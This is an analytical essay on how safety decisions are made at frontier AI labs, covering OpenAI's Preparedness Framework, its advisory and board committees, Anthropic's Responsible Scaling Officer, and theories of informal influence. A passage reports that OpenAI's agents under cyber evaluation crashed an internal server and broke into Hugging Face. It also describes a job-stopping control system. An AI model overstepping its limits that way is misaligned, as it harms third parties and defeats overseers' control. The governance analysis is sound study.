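# Formal safety roles and the informal influence of individual safety champions in AI labs

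## Safety policies, safety posts and safety champions

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems have written policies on when a model is too dangerous to release or keep training, and these policies assign parts of the decision to particular posts and committees. The same companies also employ people whose warnings influence decisions for reasons outside the policies, such as having the chief executive's trust or having once spotted a serious problem that everyone else missed. Formal safety roles and informal influence can support each other, but a company can lose one and keep the other.

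A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind are among the best known. Their models can write software, explain laboratory methods and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Many of these abilities are as easy to use for harm as for good. For example, if a model can help a bank's engineers find a security flaw, a thief could use it to find the same flaw.

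### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. METR (2025), a non-profit research group that measures what AI models can do, wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It starts with risk assessment, covering how the developer identifies and analyses dangers and which ones it is prepared to accept.

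OpenAI, for example, published its decision procedure along with its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The policy covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Other policies cover lesser harms. For severe harm, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research itself).

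Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without a human when connected to laboratory equipment.

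A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, while one rated Critical needs them during development. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified what those safeguards should be. In September 2026 it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity, the first model to get that rating, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026).

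Legislators have also started taking an interest in these documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code. It kept the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including for practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI therefore still writes, and can change, much of what binds it.

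### From the test to the board

The usual chain of decision has four links. OpenAI's version runs like this:

1. **A team tests the model.** It begins with automated evaluations, each with a score fixed in advance as a warning sign. Where those leave doubt, it can add slower work: experts trying to misuse the model, say, or a laboratory study by an outside group. The results go into a Capabilities Report.
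2. **A committee reviews the results.** OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of internal safety leaders from across the company. It judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If so, it reads a second document, the Safeguards Report, and recommends release, more testing or stronger protections.
3. **An executive decides.** The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, takes the SAG's advice and makes the final call.
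4. **The board oversees.** A board committee, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse what the executive decided. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, dated the announcement of the SSC to May 2024.

Other developers divide the work differently. Anthropic, for instance, makes a single officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying out its framework.

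Formal safety procedures have also been extending back from release into training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI took the position that structured safety documentation should come before any further frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It was still working on a framework to codify the practice. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review each time a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to the public. The SAG "may" review the resulting decisions, which is loose wording given the committee's central role in the 2025 procedure, though a short public post probably wouldn't set out exact rules.

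Very little of this process is mechanical, even on paper. Test scores inform the finding that a model has crossed a threshold, but under the 2025 policy the finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so someone has to guess how much more it can do. Someone also has to decide whether a doubtful result justifies delaying a launch for more work. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the policy gives no numerical standard, and the executive may accept whatever risk remains.

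Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that the policy guarantees no risk mitigation practices. The policy says High models "must" have safeguards, but the people who apply it also decide when a safeguard is good enough. How much the policy reduces risk therefore depends heavily on who those people are and whom they listen to.

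### A post and the person in it

Formal authority is the power that a written rule gives to whoever holds a post, whether to decide, block, advise or be informed. The SAG's right to make recommendations and the board's stronger right to reverse a decision are both formal authority. Informal influence is the ability to change decisions without a written right to do so. Most of it comes from standing, meaning the trust, reputation and relationships that make colleagues listen to a particular person. An engineer can also have it by being the only person who understands how a monitoring system works.

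A hospital ward might have a new head nurse and a senior nurse who has worked there for twenty years. The head nurse draws up the rota, approves leave and can formally object to a doctor's plan. The senior nurse can do none of this. But when a doctor is about to send a patient home and the senior nurse remarks that the patient doesn't look right, the doctor examines him again. If the head nurse had made the same remark in her first week, the doctor might well have pointed to the normal test results and sent him home.

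If the senior nurse retires and the hospital hires someone with identical qualifications, every post is still filled and the rules haven't changed, but the doctor has lost a warning that used to make him stop. He may come to trust the new nurse as much, or more, but that will take time and some warnings that turn out to be right. The old nurse could also have been wrong half the time without the doctor keeping count, so this kind of trust isn't proof of good judgment, whether on a ward or in an AI lab.

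A safety champion is a person who pushes for caution beyond what the job requires and uses up personal standing in doing so. For example, a researcher who asks the chief executive to delay a launch, and whose fears then look exaggerated, will probably find the next request harder to make. Champions may or may not hold a safety post. An engineer on a product team who keeps raising the same unwelcome risk with senior managers may be one. A head of safety who only runs the tests well and reports the results honestly is doing the job properly, but isn't a champion in this sense.

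### Whistleblowers and compliance officers

Two other kinds of people also get in the way of a risky decision, and it is easy to run them together with champions.

A whistleblower differs from a safety champion in taking information about wrongdoing or danger outside the organization, to a regulator, legislator or journalist. (Some laws also protect people who report misconduct to a manager.) The whistleblower relies on someone else's power to force a change, and usually loses colleagues' trust by doing so. A champion needs that trust to persuade people inside the organization who are free to say no.

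The same person can work on safety inside a lab and later criticize it from outside. David Robinson, who had worked on OpenAI's safety transparency, left in autumn 2026 and published his criticisms. He had come to believe that change from within was nearly impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He now addresses an audience outside the company, whether or not he counts as a whistleblower.

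Like most champions, a compliance officer works inside the lab, but the officer applies existing rules. If a framework requires biological testing before release, the officer checks that the team has run the tests and filed the report, and objects until it has. A champion might read the same report and argue that the tests were too easy, or that the launch should wait because of a danger the framework doesn't list.

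A compliance officer doesn't need to be liked or admired to point out a missing report, because the officer's authority comes mostly from the rule. This is a large advantage, but it disappears where no rule exists, and frontier AI keeps producing situations that the people who drafted the rules hadn't met.

OpenAI's policy leaves some room between these roles by letting any employee use an internal channel to report a suspected breach of the framework or raise concerns about how the company is carrying it out. But an employee may need considerable standing to get executives to agree with a concern about something the rules permit.

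### What changes when the person changes

If a respected advocate of caution leaves an AI lab and a competent successor takes the same post with the same written powers, has anything changed?

One can reasonably argue that replacing the person in a safety post makes little difference, because the successor receives the same reports, attends the same meetings and has the same right to object. Organizations write duties down so that they outlast the people who perform them, and a safety process that fails when one researcher resigns was already a poor one. OpenAI expects the chair of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to rotate, because it thinks a committee needs fresh perspectives as well as continuity.

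Replacing the person in a safety post may change the results even if the rules stay the same. If a committee can only recommend and an executive decides, the recommendation's effect depends on the executive's willingness to act on it, which may depend on who gives the advice. This matters less where the post carries a real power to block, though the holder must still be willing to use it against people he or she works with every day. The effect of replacing the holder therefore probably varies with how much of the job consists of persuasion. Results may also improve, since the successor may have influence with the executive that the predecessor lacked.

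The question has become practical because OpenAI's senior safety posts have changed hands so often. A second person became head of safety systems in 2024, and a third took over on an interim basis in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). By The Next Web's count, the company dissolved three safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026. OpenAI disputes a Financial Times report, described in Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), that it disbanded a fourth in July.

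Turnover on this scale doesn't show that safety work got worse, or that the people who left were champions. Fortune (2026) reported that executives with no safety role, including the heads of OpenAI's video app and its science division, were leaving the company over the same months. Gizmodo joked about the turnover in safety jobs but found no direct evidence that the July departure was a cover for cutting safety procedures to ship products faster.

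Real successions are messier than the hypothetical one because the post can change along with the person. When the interim head of safety systems took over in July 2026, OpenAI also moved its safety teams under a vice-president responsible for both research and safety. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* gives the arguments for and against such a move. Safety staff who work beside the developers can catch problems before the important choices are fixed, whereas a separate team is better placed to resist people whose job is to make the model more capable. If executives later pay more or less attention to safety warnings, the organization chart alone won't show whether the cause is the new person or the new reporting line.

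## What a safety policy lets an office-holder do

The powers that come with a safety post determine how much its holder has to rely on persuasion, and job titles are a poor guide to those powers. One "head of safety" may be able to stop a launch, while another can only write a memo about it. A simple test is whether a decision, such as releasing a model, could go ahead under the policy if the office-holder did nothing. If it couldn't, the holder has power even when nobody likes or trusts them; otherwise, they have to persuade someone else.

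### Six kinds of written right

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Friday, and Ana holds a safety post there. The policy might give her any of these rights:

- To decide. The choice is Ana's, so there is no release until she makes it.
- To veto. Someone else chooses, but Ana can stop them. If the policy requires her approval, her silence is enough to stop the release. If it only lets her reverse the decision, her silence lets the release through, and she has to notice the problem and act.
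- To recommend. Ana gives her opinion and someone else may reject it. She has a little more power if that person must wait for her opinion. Otherwise the release can happen on Friday with her report half-written.
- To be informed. The release breaks the policy if nobody sends Ana the test results, but once she has them she can't stop anything.
- To escalate. Ana can take her objection to the board without asking the chief executive first. The release still happens on Friday unless the policy freezes it until the board replies.
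- To command staff and computing resources. Ana can order another week of testing, or have a training run shut down, and people must comply. If she has to ask someone else for the staff and machines, she is only recommending.

Some of these rights can give an office-holder more power than their names suggest. If the release has to wait for Ana's final review and she keeps asking for more data, her right to be informed works as a temporary veto.

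### The rules in Appendix B

Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) contains about a page of rules on who decides what. "Leadership" there means the chief executive or a delegate. The table applies the six rights to the release of a model.

| Right | Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Leadership | Board and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | No | Yes | Only by stepping in |
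| Veto | No | Has the decision itself | The board can reverse a decision |
| Recommend | Yes, but leadership needn't wait | Has the decision itself | Can go further and give orders |
| Be informed | Yes, through test and safeguard reports | Yes, through SAG's advice | Yes, and the SSC can demand more |
| Escalate to the board | No written route | Reports to the SSC on request | Already there |
| Command resources | Can request tests | Yes | The board can order a change of course |

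SAG is weak mainly because of a clause that OpenAI added "for the avoidance of doubt". It lets leadership make decisions without SAG taking part, so SAG cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. The wording even lets the chief executive approve a release on Wednesday when SAG is ready to meet on Thursday, though OpenAI may have wanted only to stop a slow committee from delaying a launch indefinitely.

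Elsewhere, the framework requires staff to send SAG a report on every covered model before release, so cutting the group out altogether would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. Together, the clauses most likely mean that staff must give SAG the evidence, but leadership doesn't have to give it time to respond.

SAG does decide some things earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. It can also call for deeper tests or an independent expert's opinion on the evidence.

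Say a product team wants to ship a small update and thinks the old safety reports still apply. If the case is ambiguous, SAG can rule that the framework covers the update, and the team then has to test it and write a report. SAG might then find that the model has reached the High threshold and that its safeguards are too weak, but it can only send that finding to leadership as a recommendation, which leadership can reject.

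It's debatable whether that release would break the rule that High models must have adequate safeguards. The framework makes SAG responsible for judging whether safeguards are adequate, but it also gives leadership "all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk. Overruling SAG would at least leave a record, because OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, to let employees ask for a summary of its recommendation and to publish its own reasons for major releases. But OpenAI can redact or summarize what it publishes, and no clause requires leadership to tell SAG why it rejected the advice.

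Leadership also appoints the members of SAG, which advises it, to renewable one-year terms, and it appoints the rotating chair. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so even a divided SAG can produce a single recommendation. To stay on, a member who spent the year objecting to launches would need the people who wanted those launches to reappoint them. The rules don't protect members who speak up, though this doesn't show that members hold back.

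Leadership also controls money and staff. SAG can recommend investments in safeguards for future models, and leadership decides whether to pay for them. If a severe risk develops suddenly, the procedure is for SAG to process the report urgently and for its chair to coordinate with leadership, but even then the chair has no written power to switch anything off.

The board's power to reverse a decision is much stronger, but it comes later. Appendix B does not require a release to wait for the board or the SSC. This is tolerable for a model that runs only on computers OpenAI controls, because the board could order the company to take it offline. If OpenAI had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), other people would have copies and a reversal would come too late.

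SAG has no written route to the board either. Its recommendations go to leadership, and the SSC gets its reports from leadership, so directors might learn of a rejected warning only from the people who rejected it. In practice, a SAG chair who knows one of the directors could call them, but the next chair may not know any.

### The committee's power after the restructuring

Appendix B is out of date on the board's role. In October 2025, OpenAI finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public. The SSC is now a committee of the nonprofit that oversees the corporation. It can require the corporation to reduce a risk,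 including by halting a release.

The SSC also has an approval right over the corporation's actions "relating to safety and security". This looks like the stronger kind of veto, where a decision can't proceed until the committee approves it. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract language or explained which actions the right covers. Releasing a powerful model presumably counts. Restarting an evaluation after a security failure might count too, or OpenAI might treat it as an engineering matter that never reaches the committee.

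In practice, the SSC is also limited in how closely it can examine the corporation's work. Not For Private Gain points out that the committee's members are part-time directors, and found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation. All of the nonprofit's directors except SSC chair Zico Kolter also sit on the corporation's board, so the committee's other members review a company they help direct. The agreements partly address this by requiring directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they make safety and security decisions.

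### What has replaced the 2025 text

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, a month after it disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds that the framework had treated as hypothetical. Outside organisations are to take part in the revision, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

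OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it ran out of time. When it announced Astra's Critical rating in *Path to Astra* on September 1, the framework still specified no safeguards for a model at that level. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI was improvising Astra's protections. If SAG judged whether those protections were adequate, it had no published Critical standard to compare them with. That makes its members' judgment, and leadership's trust in that judgment, more important.

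There is no sign that OpenAI had published a replacement for Appendix B by mid-November 2026. The closest thing is its November 18 statement on stage-by-stage safety reviews. Under the 2025 text, SAG itself judges thresholds and safeguards, whereas OpenAI now refers to "our determinations", which "may be reviewed with" SAG.

This probably means that SAG will get only the difficult cases, which would make sense because the new reviews also cover models that are still in research or that only employees use. Even so, it leaves a compulsory safety review without a named reviewer. Taken literally, it would also weaken SAG in two ways, since someone else would make the finding and SAG might never see it.

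A similar gap exists in Control Room, a system that OpenAI introduced the same month to track and stop research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every job in which a model takes steps on its own must have an approved safety case (a structured argument that the work is safe enough). Each time a job requests output from the model, software checks whether the job still has permission to run. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. After a stop instruction, the model can keep producing output for at most 35 seconds.

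Whoever approves the safety cases would therefore hold a veto. A researcher who found the approver unconvincing still couldn't run the job. But Raj's account doesn't identify the approver. If it is a safety officer, that officer has gained a power that SAG never had. If it is the manager of the team running the job, the software enforces a decision by someone with a strong interest in approving it.

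California law is another possible source of compulsion, but it does little for the safety posts themselves. It can penalize OpenAI for breaking its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements. Not For Private Gain objects that this document leaves out SAG's responsibility for judging threat models, thresholds and safeguards. The framework requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on recommendations from SAG and outside experts "as available and appropriate". It also refers readers to Appendix B for more detail on how OpenAI governs releases. A lawyer could argue that this reference brings in SAG's fuller role, but a SAG chair would not want to rely on that argument just before a launch.

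The safety posts also have little control over changes to these rules. SAG, the head of safety systems and the head of preparedness can propose updates to the legal document, but so can executives, and OpenAI's legal department runs the process. The SSC receives important changes "for oversight", with no stated requirement that it approve them. SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides. SAG could therefore advise against a cut in its own powers but could not prevent it.

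### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic has given one officer much more than an advisory role. Under version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in October 2024, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approved training and release decisions based on the capability and safeguard assessments. The chief executive and the RSO together made the final finding on whether a model had stayed below a dangerous threshold. On a natural reading, the RSO could stop a release under the policy by withholding approval, so the post passes the test that SAG fails.

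Under the same version, the RSO received reports that the company was breaking the policy and had to promptly notify the board of any breach that posed a material risk of catastrophe. If a chief executive had asked the RSO to keep such a breach quiet, complying would have broken the policy again. The RSO also reviewed major contracts, made judgment calls on what the policy meant and oversaw its implementation, including whether the work had enough resources. Overseeing resources gave the RSO less power than controlling a budget would have.

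The chief executive and the RSO proposed changes to the policy, which then needed the board's approval. The board also had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

Anthropic has since revised its 2024 policy, so its Responsible Scaling Officer may now have different powers. But the 2024 version shows that a lab can give a single safety officer a formal right of approval. It is less clear whether this is safer than a committee's advice. An officer who is too easily satisfied can approve a dangerous model, and nobody else in a safety post has to agree. A committee has more people who might spot the mistake, though OpenAI's leadership is free to ignore its committee's advice.

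### Whether anyone has used these powers

The best evidence comes from Kolter's testimony in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit founding. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter as saying that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the SSC asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He testified that the committee met no pushback.

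This is good evidence that the SSC has slowed releases. Kolter was testifying in court, and the group that quotes him is a critic of OpenAI with no obvious reason to make its oversight look good. The many informal delays may be more revealing than the two formal requests. They suggest that OpenAI was waiting for the committee's final review. If so, the SSC could delay a launch just by asking a question, without anyone invoking a veto.

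But Kolter used the word "requested", and an unopposed request doesn't show what would happen if executives resisted. Perhaps OpenAI's executives knew that the committee could compel them and saw no point in arguing. They may also have respected Kolter, or the delays may have been short and had little effect on the company. Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its powers, so it's hard to tell whether the executives were responding to formal authority or acting out of goodwill.

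Formal review appeared less reliable in another deposition from the same trial. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said chief executive Sam Altman had once wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Murati left OpenAI in 2024, so the episode predates the current framework, and it is one executive's account of another. But any right to review models can fail in the same way if the people who should submit a model believe it's exempt, because the reviewers may never find out about it.

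Something similar may have happened before the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain recounts that on June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, and the agents then broke into Hugging Face that month. It isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures. The committee's power to halt a release would have helped little anyway, because the damage came from a model under test.

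OpenAI's SSC can halt a release, and executives must comply whatever they think of its chair. A competent stranger who took over as chair tomorrow would lead a committee with that power, even if they didn't yet know which questions to ask or which engineer would give a straight answer. A competent stranger chairing SAG could insist on more tests and put an unwelcome finding on record, but beyond that could only give advice, which leadership could reject or not wait for. If personal standing matters anywhere in OpenAI's safety process, it should matter most for the SAG chair.

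## What personal standing is and when it outweighs a written rule

Executives listen to an adviser for several reasons, only some of which also apply to the adviser's successor.

### Five reasons to give way

In *The Bases of Social Power* (1959), the psychologists John French and Bertram Raven classified power by the reason the other person complies:

- Reward power: you can give them something they want.
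- Coercive power: you can punish them.
- Legitimate power: they accept that you have a right to tell them what to do.
- Expert power: they think you know more about the matter than they do.
- Referent power: they identify with you or want to be like you, which is close to Max Weber's idea of charisma.

A chief executive's post gives its holder reward, coercive and legitimate power through control over pay, the ability to fire people and a recognized right to run the company. The chair of OpenAI's SAG gets only a legitimate claim to offer advice, and can't hand out bonuses or punish anyone. Most of the chair's power over executives therefore has to be expert or referent, and a successor doesn't inherit either by taking the job.

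French and Raven defined each kind of power by what the influenced person believes. A researcher can therefore have expert power while being wrong, and a better researcher has none if nobody recognizes their expertise. They also expected expert power to be narrow. An executive who trusts a biologist's view of a bioweapons test has no special reason to trust the biologist's prediction of what a competitor will do next month. Referent power is broader, so an executive who admires the biologist may listen on both subjects, though it isn't clear that this is good for the company.

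"The Bases of Social Power" distinguishes expert power from the influence of information itself. If a researcher shows an executive a recording of a model helping a tester break into a bank, the executive may be alarmed no matter who brought it. But much safety evidence is harder to interpret, and the executive has to decide whether to believe someone else's interpretation.

### The licence to dissent

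Executives may also tolerate an objection because of what the objector has done before. To explain why leaders seem to follow their group's norms and yet are the people who change them, Hollander (1958) argued in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit* that they do these things at different times. A new member builds up "idiosyncrasy credit" by doing good work and behaving as the group expects, and can later spend it on behaving differently.

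Hollander defined this credit as the accumulated good impressions that others have of a person. The more credit a person has, the further they can depart from the group's shared expectations before the others penalize them. When the credit runs out, the group stops treating the person as a member.

Members gain credit mainly through competence at the group's work, though likeability and status elsewhere also help, so a famous scientist joins a lab with some credit already. Each departure from expectations uses some up. Hollander suggested that the same departure uses up less of a high-status member's credit, which would mean that established people both have more credit and lose it more slowly.

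Suppose a researcher who has helped ship three models asks to delay the fourth by two weeks. Her colleagues assume she has a reason, though they might resent the same request from a new hire. If the delay turns up nothing, she loses a little standing, whereas a new hire might lose all of it. Her standing with one group also doesn't carry over to another, so she could have plenty with the engineers and none with the sales team.

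How much standing a person loses by objecting depends on what colleagues expect of them. Colleagues expect a head of safety to object now and then, so a routine objection should do little damage to that person's standing. Keeping quiet might do more, since Hollander thought a leader could lose status by playing safe when the group wanted something bolder. He also thought members need to believe the leader sincerely wants to belong. An objector whom colleagues suspect of wanting the company to fail will probably struggle, however good the objections are.

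This is a theory, not an experiment, and Hollander acknowledged that a single balance of credit is only an approximation. If researchers do earn the right to be heard by going along with the group, one who is worried about safety may have to help release several models before anyone listens to her about the next, and by then she may have got used to not objecting.

### Whom people ask and whom they trust

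Competent and well-liked people can still lack influence if they are poorly placed in their workplace's networks. In *Being in the Right Place* (1984), Brass measured employees' positions in networks of workflow, communication and friendship. These positions correlated strongly with how much influence supervisors and other employees thought each person had. They also correlated with promotion to supervisor, so a good position in the network may help someone win a formal post. Being seen as powerful could also improve a person's position, because people seek out colleagues they believe to be powerful.

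Krackhardt and Hanson (1993), in *Informal Networks*, distinguish the advice network, which shows whom people go to with technical problems, from the trust network, which shows whom they share delicate information with and back in a crisis. They describe a computer company whose chief executive put a respected technical expert, Tom Harris, in charge of a strategy group. Many colleagues relied on Harris for advice, but he had a trust link with only one. Within two months the group was deadlocked. The chief executive then added a widely trusted co-leader, and members started to make concessions within weeks.

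The case uses fictional names and comes from the authors' own consulting, with no comparison group, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. The same thing could happen in an AI lab, where everyone might ask a particular engineer how to read a biology evaluation but nobody would tell him that they had botched one.

The chief executive in the story also believed that the head of one division was central to its trust network, when that person was actually marginal. An executive choosing a new head of safety could make the same mistake.

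Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, studied brokers, people whose contacts connect groups that otherwise seldom talk. Among managers at a large American electronics company, brokers were more likely to express ideas, and senior managers were less likely to dismiss those ideas and more likely to rate them as valuable. Burt's explanation is that people inside a group tend to think alike, so someone with contacts in several groups sees more options and can explain one group's knowledge in terms another group understands.

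In an AI lab, the broker might be a safety researcher who knows the product team well. She can tell the team which feature caused the problem and that removing it would take four days, rather than just reporting that a model crossed a warning score. But senior managers judged which ideas were good in Burt's study, so brokers may have done better partly because they knew what senior managers like to hear. Burt also cites research that found brokerage to be an advantage in organized crime and fraud.

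*Uncertainty, Social Location and Influence in Decision Making* found that people with links outside the organization had more influence when the task and its environment were more uncertain. Judging a new model's dangers is very uncertain work, so a researcher with good contacts among government testers or academics would probably gain influence there.

Kilduff and Krackhardt note in *Interpersonal Networks in Organizations* (2008) that a person's power to act depends partly on how others perceive their relationships. If engineers believe that the chief executive reads Ana's messages, they will take their worries to her. Her messages then contain more worth reading, so the belief becomes true even if it was false at first.

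### Two thought experiments

Suppose Ana chairs a safety committee that can only advise. She tells the chief executive that a launch should wait a week, and he agrees. We can judge how much of this was due to Ana and how much to her post by imagining someone else in the post giving the same advice, and then Ana giving it without the post.

In the stranger test, someone the chief executive has never met holds Ana's post and says the same words as Ana. In the no-post test, Ana says the same words but has no safety post. The results of the two tests can combine in four ways.

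| A stranger in the post | Ana without the post | What probably caused the delay |
|---|---|---|
| He delays | He delays | The argument itself, or else Ana and the post would each have been enough |
| He delays | He launches | The post |
| He launches | He delays | Ana's standing |
| He launches | He launches | Ana and the post in combination |

If he would launch in both cases, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the influence was Ana's. Perhaps he listens only to people he trusts and has time only for people whose post puts them in the meeting. Removing either his trust in her or her post would then remove all of the influence.

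The stranger test shows how much the executive's response depends on who is speaking, but it can overstate Ana's personal influence. She may have earned his trust through five years of weekly meetings that she attended only because of her post. The stranger would attend the same meetings and might be just as trusted in five years. It is also unrealistic to have the stranger say the same words, because a newcomer might not have noticed the problem.

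The no-post test shows what a post adds to a person who already has some standing. It goes wrong because standing helps people get posts and lasts after they leave them. If Ana had stepped down yesterday, the chief executive would still see her as effectively the committee's chair, so the test would understate how much the post had done for her. It could also overstate the post's effect, because without the post she might never have received the test results, and the chief executive might wonder why she no longer had the job.

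Both answers therefore depend on when one asks. A stranger's first week in the post shows what the company has lost for now, but a comparison after two years shows more about whether someone in that post can rebuild it.

### How an adviser can control a decision

An economic model explains how someone with no right to decide can still control many decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In the model, a superior holds formal authority and a subordinate makes recommendations. They are choosing among several projects that look identical until someone studies them.

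To put this in an AI lab, suppose an executive and a safety adviser are choosing which extra safeguard, if any, to add before a launch. At least one option is a disaster (it ruins the product and stops no attacks, say), so neither wants to pick at random. The decision then goes like this:

1. The executive studies the options and, with probability E, learns what each would do. She picks her favourite, whatever the adviser thinks.
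2. With probability 1 − E, she learns nothing. The adviser has studied the options too, and with probability e he has learned what each would do. He recommends his favourite and she approves it, because she expects to gain from it and her own guess might be the disaster.
3. If neither has learned anything, they add no safeguard.

The adviser has real authority when he is informed and she isn't. The probability of that is (1 − E)e.

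The executive gets a benefit B from her favourite option, and the adviser gets b from his. Their interests overlap, so each also gains something from the other's favourite. On average, the executive gets a fraction α of B when the adviser's favourite wins, and he gets a fraction β of b when hers does. Learning costs them g_P(E) and g_A(e) in time and effort. Their expected payoffs are:

Executive: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g_P(E)

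Adviser: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g_A(e)

In each line, the first term covers cases where the executive is informed, and the middle term covers cases where only the adviser is informed.

Aligned interests give the adviser more control in two ways. The executive will approve his preferred option without understanding it only if she doesn't expect to lose from it. And the closer α is to 1, the less she gains by checking his work, so she checks less. A safety champion who wants very different things from the executive may therefore know a great deal and still have little real authority.

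In an invented example, the executive understands 30% of decisions, so E = 0.3. A long-serving champion understands 80%, so e = 0.8, and he controls 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of decisions. His successor has the same post and written powers but understands only 40%, perhaps because fewer engineers confide in him. The successor therefore controls 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of decisions, which is half the champion's real authority.

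The share of decisions that nobody understands rises from 14% to 42%, and in this example those launches go ahead without an extra safeguard. If B is 100 and α is 0.6, the executive's expected benefit before subtracting the cost of learning also falls, from 63.6 to 46.8.

Suppose the company tries to fix this by giving the successor a formal right to decide. He then controls the 40% of decisions he understands, which is still less than the 56% the champion controlled through advice alone. In the model, the right also encourages him to learn more, since nobody can overrule him, but he would have to understand more than 56% of decisions to overtake the champion. Knowledge can therefore outweigh a written right, provided that the executive lacks that knowledge and the champion and executive want roughly similar things.

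Keeping E at 0.3 simplifies the arithmetic but departs slightly from the model, in which an executive with a less informed adviser gains more from studying the options herself. With the figures above, the marginal benefit of doing so rises from 52 to 76. If she raised E to 0.45, the share of decisions that nobody understood would be 33% instead of 42%, and the successor would control only 22%. The executive's own work, not the adviser's, would repair part of the damage.

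She may not have time for that work. Aghion and Tirole show that overloaded and hurried superiors study proposals less and approve more of them. This can help a safety adviser at a lab that is always in a hurry, but if the product manager is the one who understands the decision, she will approve what the product manager prefers instead.

In the model, the champion may also prefer to keep the executive ignorant, because his control depends on her ignorance. With β also set to 0.6, he gets 60% of his maximum benefit if she learns the facts, and has an 80% chance of getting all of it if she doesn't. The successor, who has only a 40% chance, would rather that she learned them. A real champion might care too much about safety to withhold information, but an executive can't assume that.

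The model assumes that an informed subordinate knows the facts perfectly, so the executive has no reason to doubt his judgement. We can extend the theory to let her doubt it. Let t be the share of his recommendations that she accepts when she can't check them. His real authority is then (1 − E)et. If an adviser understands 80% of decisions but she believes him only half the time, he controls 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 28% of decisions, the same as the ill-informed successor whom she always believes.

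The ill-informed adviser needs engineers to talk to him, while the doubted one needs a record of correct warnings or an outside expert to back him up.

A small difference in trust can also have a large effect. Suppose the executive gains 60 units of value from following sound advice and loses 240 from following bad advice. She should follow an adviser only if she thinks he is more than 80% likely to be right. She would then always follow someone she rates at 85% and never someone she rates at 75%.

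### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board used its formal power to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned five days later after employees protested, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The best evidence of what happened is sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman, although most of the witnesses had taken part in the dispute they described.

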